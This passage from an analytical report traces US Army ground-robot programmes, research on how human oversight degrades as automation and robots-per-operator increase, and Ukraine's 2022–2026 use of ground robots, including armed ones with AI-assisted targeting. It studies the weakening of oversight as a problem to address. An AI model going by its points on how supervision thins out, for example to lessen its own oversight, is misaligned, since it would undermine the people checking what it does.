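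The Army then tested 80 carriers from four companies with two infantry brigades for six months (U.S. Army, *Small robotic mule, other unmanned ground systems on the horizon*). Each had to carry 1,000 pounds and cover 60 miles in three days. The winner, in 2020, was a General Dynamics vehicle that was roughly what Massey's soldiers had asked for. It became the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport, or S-MET. A soldier leads it on a tether or steers it with a one-handed remote control. General Dynamics Land Systems' *S-MET* lists autonomous resupply as a future capability.

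Deliveries began in November 2022 with a batch of 16, according to Army Recognition's *General Dynamics delivers to US Army 16 S-MET Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport* (2022). Between May and October 2025, Army Reserve researchers studied how soldiers were using the carrier, to help set requirements for the next version. NextGen Defense reports that they combined surveys and interviews with operational data and asked which features soldiers found most useful. An (2026) writes in *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule* that the researchers wanted a broad range of users.

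### Trucks that follow a leader

Convoys looked better suited to automatic driving, since trucks mostly use roads and a person can drive the lead truck. At Fort Polk in Louisiana, the 41st Transportation Company tested kits that let unmanned trucks follow a manned one. A typical convoy had one manned vehicle and nine followers, according to Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021). Soldiers rode in the trucks while the software drove at least 2,000 miles. They also worked through scenarios that their unit had helped to write (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, *The Future is now at JRTC*, 2021).

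A mileage total does not show how often soldiers had to take the wheel or how closely they were watching. Even if they had never needed to intervene in 2,000 miles, the true rate could have been as high as one intervention every 670 miles, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If those miles were counted truck by truck, nine followers on a 100-mile trip would cover 900 miles, so they could need help more than once per trip on average. An army that wants to leave the cabs empty needs far more than 2,000 miles of testing.

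The Army expected to add to what the trucks could do. The U.S. Army's *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* quotes Alfred Grein, then acting director of the Army's vehicle research centre, on adding remote and semi-autonomous functions now that the hardware was in place: "All we have to do is update the software." Successive updates could make the same truck more autonomous without attracting much notice, but Grein announced the plan openly, and the next update was already undergoing safety tests at another base.

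By 2021 the company at Fort Polk had received 60 systems, but the Army stopped the project before production. Breaking Defense reported that some of the trucks would have to go back to their original configuration, and that the Army would hold a competition for commercial driving kits instead of developing its own.

In 2025 the Army similarly cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which it had wanted to fight alongside crewed armoured vehicles. Robotics Press' *U.S. Army Cancels Robotic Combat Vehicle Program* gives the Army's reasons as poor automatic driving off the road and unreliable communications under enemy interference. The outlet is minor, so this explanation needs some caution, but it fits what was already known. The two problems also make each other worse. A vehicle that drives well can carry on when the link fails, but one that gets stuck in a field needs its operator's help and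 is stranded without the link.

### Technology, trust or need?

Distrust cannot explain most of the delay. The S-MET that the Army bought has very little autonomy, yet its first deliveries still came ten years after Massey's first evaluation. MDARS users wanted more ways to use their robots, and soldiers rejected the SMSS as a patrol vehicle because of its engine. Soldiers who did distrust automatic driving may have been right, since anyone who has watched a carrier roll over has good reason not to walk in front of it while it steers itself.

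Immature technology explains more, particularly for vehicles that had to move fast across country or follow a person closely. It does not fully explain why the Army cancelled the Autonomous Navigation System. The Army had a panel of robotics experts compare the system with six others, including Google's driverless car. The panel found it no better at basic driving, but noted that it had worked off the road, while the commercial systems had run almost entirely on paved roads. The panel took ten days and held no field trials, and the Army cancelled the system before any independent operational test, so nobody had established how it would perform with soldiers.

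GAO's evidence suggests that need and money mattered more. The Pentagon had tried and failed several times to approve a formal requirement for a self-driving vehicle, partly because users kept changing their priorities. General Dynamics offered to finish its work for $35 million, but the Army declined. Cancelling the system and the vehicle planned for it would free about $2.5 billion over five years. Commanders in the field had urgently asked for robots to counter roadside bombs, but the requests ranked too low for funding, partly because the bomb sensors were not ready.

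American ground programmes also often fail when they involve no robots. In an article on the early contracts for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, Breaking Defense warned that the vehicle could join a long list of cancelled projects. It reported that between 1995 and 2010 the Army had spent $32 billion on 22 major programmes that never reached the field. The cancellation of a robot programme is therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong with the robot.

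A bomb-sniffing version of PackBot shows how quickly the Army could move when it had a definite problem to solve. John Parmentola, the Army research official who led the work, told Aylward that his team had a prototype 90 days after receiving the money. The Army eventually bought more than 200. Parmentola had started with the technology, then found an Army school that had already asked for a way to inspect the underside of vehicles. He thought Pentagon officials generally spent the least time on defining the problem. The robot was also small and remotely controlled, and that simplicity surely helped. A colleague still had to win over what Parmentola called a culture opposed to robots.

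### After Ukraine's example

Ukraine's heavy use of ground robots to carry supplies has given other armies a clearer idea of what such vehicles are for. In November 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026) reported that many of the American vehicles are more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys, which are cheap enough to lose. That month, Shephard's *Clearer military requirements could unlock UGV market growth* called actual worldwide uptake "slow and haphazard" and argued that Western armies would buy more only once they had defined roles for the vehicles and funded them. GAO had found much the same gap 14 years earlier.

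Copying Ukraine may also be harder than it looks. War on the Rocks pointed out in September 2026 that an army fighting far from home has to bring its own spare parts, repair teams and communications. At the breakdown rate Massey saw at Fort Bliss, a company sent overseas with ten carriers could expect to repair or abandon about five on each mission.

NATO researchers are working towards common standards so that allied armies can use ground robots together. They have influenced the European Land Robot Trial, held from 15 to 19 June 2026, according to Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift*. A vehicle from the German company Diehl Defence won the trial's load-carrier event for the second year running. The US Army already has its own standard for how a robot's parts and controls communicate, which Aylward compares to a phone's operating system. Such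 a standard lets an army switch to another company's driving software without replacing the vehicle, and makes it easier to add functions.

American troops have begun to train with armed vehicles that drive themselves. At African Lion 2026, a large exercise led by US Africa Command, soldiers and Marines learned to use two such vehicles from the Seattle company Overland AI. Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) reports that the vehicles cleared barbed wire and provided covering fire.

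## What happens to oversight as more steps are automated

A soldier supervising a self-driving vehicle has to take over when the software cannot handle a situation. This is likely to happen at the edge of a ditch or in deep mud, so the soldier gets the hardest driving without the practice that easier driving would have given. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person looking after it.

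### What the operator has left to do

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which can be an odd collection. People nearly always still have to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge thought automation left them badly prepared for both.

Taking over from the software requires skill, and physical skills, especially timing, fade with disuse. If software does 90% of the driving, a technician who works with a robot for ten hours a month will drive it for only one hour. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has only watched the automation for months may have become a novice without knowing it. Remote driving makes overshooting worse, because an out-of-practice driver who sees no response for half a second tends to push the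 stick further.

Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Even Sarah, the Army operator who lost her picture for two or three seconds while driving by hand, needed a moment to get her bearings. An operator who has not been paying attention for ten minutes will probably need longer.

Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The Israeli operators of the Guardium sat at their screens for six hours at a time. They had to steer, and automatic driving would have given them less to do in that time.

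Good automation can also hide a fault. If the motor on one of a robot's tracks weakens, an operator steering by hand will notice the robot pulling to one side. Cruise control corrects the drift, so the operator may notice nothing until the motor is too weak for the correction to work. Brady and other bomb disposal operators knew each robot's quirks because they had to compensate for them by hand.

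Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short spell of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to shut themselves down if stopping is simple and cheap. Automatic shutdown suits an unarmed robot, which can usually halt and wait for help, but it is less suitable for a gun that is shooting down incoming drones. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the system.

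The paper's last irony is that operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. An army that buys self-driving vehicles to save on drivers may therefore have to spend some of the savings on training.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

Bainbridge's paper is mostly an argument, but researchers have since tested parts of it. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested whether more automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

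Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. They ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and from worst to best result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the measure rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
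|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, so the evidence there is more mixed. Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect, so taking control half a second late could count as much as crashing.

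In one of the 18 experiments, participants controlled a simulated robotic arm, which is close to bomb disposal work. This experiment appears to be the one later published as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but also reduced situation awareness, and the scores for all three effects were as strong as the method allows.

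The harm was greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on either side of this boundary, the score was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves have to keep track of the situation, and so are readier to take over.

The boundary is plausible, but the −0.90 needs caution. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, and both came from the same group in Berlin, which included two of the meta-analysis's own authors. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) offers some separate support from a simulated weapon task. When a computer located and identified the target but pilots made the final decision to release the weapon, the pilots responded faster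 on a monitoring task than under full automation. Their faster responses show that they were paying more attention, but not that they would have recovered better from a failure.

If there is a real boundary where software takes over the choice of action, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons puts its main check elsewhere. The directive requires no senior review for software that decides when to fire at a target the operator has selected, even though that software already chooses the action.

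### Nuclear crews who did not lose track

In nearly all of these experiments the participants were students or other beginners. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures, and concluded that designers should be careful about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

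Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the computer aid had never failed. A valve in the plant had failed, and one would expect a working aid to help with that. They also objected that the study measured situation awareness by asking crews which readings were important, since an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the study could not rule out a modest effect. As predicted, the crews' own ratings showed more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

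Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. The disagreement extends beyond one experiment. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should derive design principles from observing complex systems rather than try to predict performance from laboratory results.

The objection about the valve matters a lot for ground robots, because they can fail in both ways. If a self-driving carrier reaches a collapsed bridge, its software still works and may help the operator find another route, so the nuclear study is encouraging for such cases. But if targeting software marks a farmer as a gunman, the aid itself is wrong, and the nuclear study doesn't show whether an experienced operator would notice. Patriot's crews were professionals too, and one crew accepted the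 system's classification of a British Tornado as a missile.

### How trust changes during a mission

The operator of a semi-autonomous robot can often change how much control to hand over from minute to minute. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) studied this choice. Participants had to get a robot through a slalom course quickly, passing each gate on the correct side without hitting anything, while also doing other tasks. They could let the robot drive itself or steer it while it helped to prevent collisions. The experimenters had programmed the robot to turn the wrong way sometimes.

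When the robot became less reliable, people's trust changed, as did when and how often they switched modes. But their trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), which reviews this research, adds that participants were slower to return to automatic driving after it improved than they had been to abandon it.

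*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run as well as afterwards. According to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, twelve people took part in the main experiment, and their pay depended partly on their speed, collisions and wrong turns. Failures early in the run affected trust differently from failures in the middle or at the end. A questionnaire at the end did not show the trust that people had lost through early failures. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability.

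Armies often ask soldiers for their opinion at the end of a trial, but this result suggests that asking then would miss much of what happened. A soldier might stop using automatic driving after a bad first hour and still rate it well on the last day. Recording each change of mode and asking about trust several times during the trial would be better.

Another 16 people did the task with a display of the robot's confidence in its own performance. They made better choices about when to let it drive, but switched more often and had a higher workload. Yanco reports no difference in trust, and recommends showing such feedback only when the robot is failing. The comparison is a little unreliable because this group's average age was 22, compared with 37 for the first. According to a project report on the same research, on the website Grantome, however, feedback can improve trust.

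Reducing operators' situation awareness also made them trust the robot more, according to the report. They may have seen fewer of its mistakes, or felt that they had no choice but to depend on it. Rising trust may therefore mean that an operator can see less of what the robot is doing, and it does not show that the robot has improved.

### Help that adapts to workload

If constant automation lets skills and attention fade, a robot could instead take over only when its operator is busy. De Visser and Parasuraman tested this in 2011 in a simulation where one person supervised several air and ground vehicles, according to ScienceGate's *adaptive aiding*, a collection of research abstracts.

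In the first of two experiments, participants did a reconnaissance mission with software that recognised targets with low, medium or high reliability. A person and the software together did better than either alone, so even imperfect software was useful. The second experiment compared no automation, constant automation and adaptive automation, which depended on how demanding the task was. With adaptive automation, participants reported more trust, more confidence in themselves and a lower workload.

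These results are encouraging, but they concern trust and workload rather than oversight. Adaptive help also changes the operator's job without being ordered to, when the operator has the least attention to spare. Bainbridge had already warned that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling, or they will be like a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible. The "fight for control" in the Idaho experiments was an example of this confusion.

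People may not want the help when designers expect them to, either. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that operators let a computer assign work when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. The Army aviators whom Ranes and colleagues tested, however, accepted automation more readily when they felt busy. One difference is that the aviators received a prompt and could refuse it. Operators need a moment to answer a prompt, but they learn from it that their job is about to change.

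### Showing the robot's reasons

Another remedy is to show operators why the machine is doing something. According to a presentation published by NASA, this transparency could improve people's response to failures without losing the benefits of automation, a possible "free lunch".

Much of the military research comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny had people manage four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that changed the robots' plans as the mission developed. Chen and colleagues later described three levels of agent transparency. At the first level, the agent shows what it is trying to do. The second adds why, and the third adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain it is.

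Suppose an agent wants to send a supply robot by a longer route. At the lowest level of detail, the screen shows only the new route, which the operator can accept or reject but has no way to judge. At the next level, the screen also shows a report of a mine on the main road. If it shows that the report is two days old, an operator who knows that engineers cleared the road yesterday can reject the detour.

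Chen, Barnes and their colleague Julia Wright varied how much of an agent's reasoning people saw. Some explanation reduced complacency, the failure to check a machine because it usually works, but more explanation did not always help. An operator who cannot tell what an extra detail implies may find it easier to accept the agent's answer. Dzindolet's experiments showed that an explanation can also raise people's trust in an unreliable aid.

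Reading an explanation also takes time. An extra 20 seconds matters little to a technician with one robot and a bomb that is not about to go off, but it matters much more to someone with several robots.

### How many robots one person can run

Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate the largest number of robots that one person can run:

number of robots = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

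The "+ 1" is the robot the operator is checking. The rest of the formula gives the number of other robots the operator can check before that one needs attention again. If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and each check takes 20, the operator can check three others in that minute, so the limit is four robots. If an explanation on the screen lengthens each check to 40 seconds, the formula gives 2.5, which in practice means two.

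An army can also give the operator more robots. The table shows how long the operator can spend on each check if no robot may run alone for more than 60 seconds.

| Robots | Longest possible check | Share of the operator's time for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 seconds | 50% |
| 4 | 20 seconds | 25% |
| 6 | 12 seconds | 17% |
| 8 | 8.6 seconds | 13% |

The robots and their software are the same in every row. If judging a scene properly takes 20 seconds, an operator with eight robots must either judge each scene in less than half that time or leave each robot alone for 140 seconds. An operator who has to approve every action will still be in the loop, and the description of the robot's functions will be the same, but the approvals will be a weaker check on what the robots do.

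Better software can have the same effect. Suppose an upgrade lets each robot run alone for three minutes instead of one. An operator with four robots could then spend a minute on each check. But by the same formula, the operator could instead run ten robots with 20-second checks, and an army short of soldiers will be tempted to do that. The operator would be as busy as before, and each robot would get 10% of the operator's time instead of 25%.

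The formula also overestimates how many robots one operator can handle. It leaves out the time needed to remember what each robot was doing. If that takes 10 seconds, a 20-second check becomes 30 seconds and the limit falls from four robots to three. The formula also assumes that robots need attention one at a time. If each of four robots needs help a quarter of the time, at random, then when one needs help there is a 58% chance that at least one of the other three does too (1 − 0.75³).

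A more serious problem is that researchers usually judge how long a robot can run alone by how long it takes to get stuck or perform worse. By that measure, a robot driving smoothly towards the wrong house needs no help. If a guard spent 20 seconds checking each robot at the MDARS limit of 255 machines per guard, each robot would be left alone for 85 minutes between checks. That may be acceptable in a locked warehouse, where little can go wrong in that time. The time an armed robot is left alone should depend on how quickly it could do serious harm, which may be seconds.

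### Learning when to check, or ceasing to check

Operators can learn to supervise well by checking less. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, 2022) covers 16 search and rescue missions, some with operators helping the robots and some with the robots working alone. In interviews, operators said they managed the robots closely at first and came to trust them over time. One said that "you just want to take over because you don't trust them", and another remembered an intervention that had done more harm than good. Anthropic's 2026 measurements of how people use its AI agents showed a related pattern. As users gained experience, they approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, though they may also have begun giving the agent harder work.

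Evidence from cars is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies showing that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

One of Robinson's operators suggested that newcomers should build trust by watching the robots operate autonomously. Newcomers would learn what the robots normally do, but Bainbridge's argument implies that they would not learn how to take over and, if the robots performed well, would mostly learn that they didn't need to watch.

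Operators also learn much more from experience about common faults than about rare ones. If automatic driving goes wrong once in 20 trips, an operator will see about ten failures in 200 trips and should learn where they tend to happen. If it goes wrong once in 1,000 trips, the operator has an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 200 trips (0.999²⁰⁰). An operator who sees none has good grounds for trusting the robot on an ordinary trip, but has learned nothing about how it fails. As software improves, more operators will be in this position.

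Adding functions gradually could help operators with common faults, because they can learn one function before the next is added. Someone who has used retro-traverse for a year may know that it drifts indoors. If a dozen functions were added together, operators would find it much harder to work out which one had made the robot swerve. Laboratory experiments may underestimate this learning because they usually make the automation fail at random, whereas real faults often have a cause that an experienced operator can recognise, such as wet ground or low sun.

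Gradual change has two drawbacks, though. A new vehicle usually comes with a training course, but a software update may come with only a page of notes, even if it makes a year's experience with the old version misleading. Each update also removes only a little manual work, so operators may lose the ability to do the job by hand without anyone noticing.

Whether operators learn when to check the automation or stop checking it depends a good deal on whether they see failures and keep practising. An army could find out which has happened by testing how well operators recover from a failure each time it adds a function or gives an operator another robot. Testers would make the automation fail once, without warning, after a long stretch of normal work, and measure how long the operator took to notice and regain control. The surprise matters because people often miss the first failure but do much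 better once they know another could come.

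## Ground robots in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukrainian robot operators get constant practice and regularly see robots fail. In August 2026 their robots carried out 25,143 missions at the front, about one every two minutes. Operators steer most of these robots by remote control, as bomb disposal technicians did in Iraq, but over much longer distances and with enemy drones overhead. A few units have tried software that drives part of the route, and some armed robots have software that helps aim the gun.

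### From field tests to 25,000 missions a month

A UNITED24 Media photograph shows THeMIS, an Estonian evacuation robot, in field tests in Kyiv in September 2022. The government first paid for ground robots in November 2024, and the first school for their operators opened the same month, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the defence ministry's monthly figures for 2026.

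| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,940 |
| August | 25,143 |

The year's total passed 100,000 missions by 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), which adds that DELTA, the army's battle management software, recorded every mission. Units have a reason to log their trips because a second system, ePoints, awards points that they can exchange for equipment. ePoints verifies completed missions, which should limit exaggeration.

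Bidochko reports that the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. That works out to 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the growth in missions came from more units adopting robots.

Ground robots in Ukraine are used mostly for supply and evacuation. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, these make up about 95% of the robots' tasks, and combat makes up only 2%. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps's robots moved 4,500 tons in its first year, in more than 18,000 missions, and evacuated more than 600 wounded soldiers. That averages about 250 kilograms per mission, which is more than two or three soldiers could carry but far less than a truck could.

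### Why drones created the demand

Small drones with cameras and explosives now patrol a belt of land on both sides of the front and attack almost any vehicle they find there. The Jamestown Foundation estimates that these "kill zones" are 5 to 30 miles deep. Jamming used to offer some protection, but both armies now also fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, which jamming cannot affect.

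Supplies still have to cross this belt. Trucks unload well to the rear, and the loads go forward on pickups, then on motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally on soldiers' backs. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Large aerial drones help, but a commander told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that one carries only about 10 kilograms. It would need 25 flights to deliver what a ground robot brings in one trip.

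Evacuating the wounded was worse. The same commander, Eugene, who leads a company in the 92nd Assault Brigade, described a drone strike that killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to rescue a casualty. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same person. A medic told Kyiv Post that drone crews have more trouble finding a ground robot than a car because it is smaller and raises less dust.

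Ukraine is also short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of the people they should have, and that in some places no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that remote-controlled robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. On the mission CEPA's reporter watched, engineers prepared the robot beforehand, one soldier took it towards the front in a van, another drove it and a third navigated. The robot moved people out of danger but freed few of them for other work, which is why the army would like one operator to run several robots.

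Andrii Kopach, who commands a ground robot battalion in the National Guard's Khartiia corps, said that a robot usually survives only three or four missions in the most active sectors, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026). By comparison, American forces in Iraq lost one robot per 200 missions in 2006. Kopach's figure cannot hold for the whole front, because Ukraine would then have lost between 6,000 and 8,000 robots on 25,000 missions in August, while the ministry planned to contract for 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, or about 4,200 a month. Still, Ukrainian units clearly expect to lose robots at a rate that would have ended most American programmes.

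### Keeping hold of the robot

Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a Khartiia supply robot that moves at about eight kilometres per hour, so a 20-kilometre route takes two and a half hours each way. The operator has to steer the whole time, usually at night. Many early robots had a control range of only two to five kilometres.

Units extend that range with radio, Starlink satellite internet, optical fibre, or relays on aircraft and other robots, depending on what works. Eugene's company prefers a mesh network, in which several radios pass the signal along. Its range is about 7 kilometres, or 30 when a small aircraft carries a transmitter. His delivery robot has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best one. This switching, which does not control the robot's movement, may be the most useful automatic function in regular service.

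Operators often have a better view than the technicians in Iraq did. When jamming knocks out satellite positioning, Eugene's crew watches the robot through the camera of a small drone overhead and steers by trees, towers and roads. The drone shows craters that a camera near the ground would miss, but its link can also fail, and the enemy can shoot it down.

Starlink is better than radio at long range, but Eugene does not trust it as the only link. A Starlink terminal needs satellite positioning to find its satellites, so jamming can cut the connection, and trees can block it. He once navigated for a unit whose robot, connected only by Starlink, carried a casualty 1.7 kilometres through the kill zone. The connection dropped about every five metres, or roughly 340 times. The trip would have taken 13 minutes at eight kilometres per hour, but it took two and a half hours. "If they ran 100 missions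 like that, 95 would fail," he said.

A robot that could keep driving for even a few seconds without a signal would have spent far less time in the open. Yet many Ukrainian robots seem to do nothing useful when they lose contact. Bidochko writes that a robot whose video fails may get stuck in a shell hole or in the open. He writes that units next want, among other things, robots that can continue or return without communications, though iRobot's engineers had designed an automatic return almost 20 years earlier.

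Their version would not suit an evacuation very well, though, because it drives the robot back along its most recent track. If the link failed while the robot was bringing a casualty home, it would turn back towards the front. The robot needs to carry on towards safety, so its software must be able to determine which direction that is. It also needs a way to estimate its position without satellites, since jamming tends to block their signals at the same time as the link.

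Russian jamming has added to the pressure for on-board navigation. Since mid-2026 Russia has fielded systems, including Volna Kupol Garant, that flood the frequencies Starlink terminals use. Even without jamming, Starlink often cannot send enough data for the continuous video that an armed robot needs. h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) cites less dependence on Starlink as a reason for on-board driving. The Ukrainian maker TENCORE already had such a system in a combat trial by August 2026, so no outage that autumn could have started the move towards on-board navigation.

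### Trials of software that drives

The best-documented trial took place near Kharkiv. *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (Militarnyi, 28 October 2026) reports that a supply robot of Khartiia's Lava regiment drove itself along 93% of a 20-kilometre route, and an operator steered it for the other 1.4 kilometres. Later coverage, including Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026), probably describes the same run.

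Another robot had first scanned the route with a laser, and software turned the reflections into a three-dimensional map. The supply robot followed this map, using its cameras to find the road, its edges and anything in the way. The operator could change the route and set a speed for each stretch. Kopach said the operator had to take over in thick vegetation.

This method is similar to following a recorded path but more capable, with cameras to detect whatever has changed since the scan, which may be a lot in a place under daily shelling. It also requires one robot to travel through the kill zone before the first load moves, so it is worthwhile only if supply robots use the same map several times. Such reuse is quite possible on a regular route, since the map survives the loss of a robot.

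In October h.ua quoted Kopach as saying that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat, but by the end of November he was reported as saying that the software could manage only 20 to 30% of typical routes on average, because of rough ground and barriers. That could mean it can drive four to six kilometres of a typical 20-kilometre route, or complete only one route in four. Under either reading, the 93% figure came from a route that suited the software.

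According to Kopach, automatic driving lets the crew concentrate on drones, mines and ambushes. That is a sensible use of the attention it saves, because a person steering around potholes through a camera has little attention left to watch for drones, which destroy far more robots than potholes do. However, he also told Militarnyi that the system turns the driver into a dispatcher, and that the aim is for one operator to supervise several vehicles. An operator cannot spend the same time both watching for threats and supervising more vehicles.

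Taking over from the software is also harder in Ukraine than in a laboratory. Bainbridge's advice that automation should shut itself down safely works for a robot in a warehouse, but a robot that stops on an open road near Kharkiv is an easy target. If the software stops the robot in front of a thicket, the operator has to look away from the drone feed, work out what the robot is facing and drive on before the enemy notices it.

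TENCORE's trial is harder to judge. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) relays the company's account of a late-August mission in which TerMIT robots with TENCORE's AI KIT module took 17 hours to complete a route. It does not report the distance or how often a person took over.

AI KIT needs no laser map. Off the road, it looks for a way through or for tracks left by other vehicles, and estimates whether the robot can cross the ground ahead. Old tracks usually mark firm ground, but they may be mined, because an enemy will lay mines where vehicles go. AI KIT assesses an obstacle by its size and general nature, and does not need to identify it as a fallen tree or a wrecked car. If the way is blocked, the robot follows a preset rule. At night, AI KIT uses a thermal camera.

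TENCORE calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Ukrainian media also described Lava's run two months later as a first. The American MDARS robot had patrolled an airfield in Djibouti by itself years earlier, so both claims depend on what counts as a military operation and what counts as AI.

The company's account of its orders is more informative than its claim to be first. It says that most of the missions customers request need a robot that can drive without an operator, a communications link or satellite positioning, and that it is still developing this ability. TerMIT can already unload its cargo automatically at the end of a route, but nobody has asked for it to do so while out of contact. Customers apparently want the robot to cross the kill zone on its own, but want a person watching when it reaches their comrades. The company sells the driving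 software, so it has an interest in reporting demand for it, but it has no obvious reason to invent the lack of demand for automatic unloading.

By December 2026 the main functions had reached very different stages.

| Function | State | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between communication links | In use | An operator's account to CEPA |
| Following a set path, avoiding simple obstacles | In use on some robots | Bidochko |
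| Driving along a laser-mapped route | Combat trial | The regiment's account |
| Finding a way across unmapped ground | Combat trial | The maker's account |
| Unloading at the end of a route | Available | The maker's account |
| Driving without a link or satellite positioning | In development | TENCORE, and a rival's product launch |
| Marking targets and helping to aim | In use on some armed robots | Reports of the Kinburn landing |

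The rival is the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision, which also contributed to Lava's trial. Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026) describes its module, but the product launch does not show that units use it. The head of Ark Robotics, another maker, estimated that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, adds that sensors for automatic driving are getting cheaper, but even the latest machine vision works poorly on churned-up ground. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that Ukraine would probably solve the problem.

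### Armed robots and the people behind them

Combat missions are a small share of the total but get most of the publicity. In the summer of 2025, a robot called Droid TW 12.7, armed with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction for 45 days. The 3rd Army Corps called this Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) makes clear that a person operated the gun remotely. Drones overhead spotted Russian soldiers and passed their positions to the operator.

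Other "robotic" operations also depended on many people. In December 2024 Khartiia attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and aerial drones. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the attack was not fully autonomous because the vehicles needed human operators. The Lava regiment later destroyed a Russian strongpoint without sending anyone onto the battlefield, but its press service mentioned dozens of planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and signallers (Militarnyi, *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces*).

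In July 2026 an unmanned boat landed an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast. The robot had a machine gun with AI-assisted targeting. Bidochko writes that it engaged targets, while Noone says the outcome of the raid is unclear.

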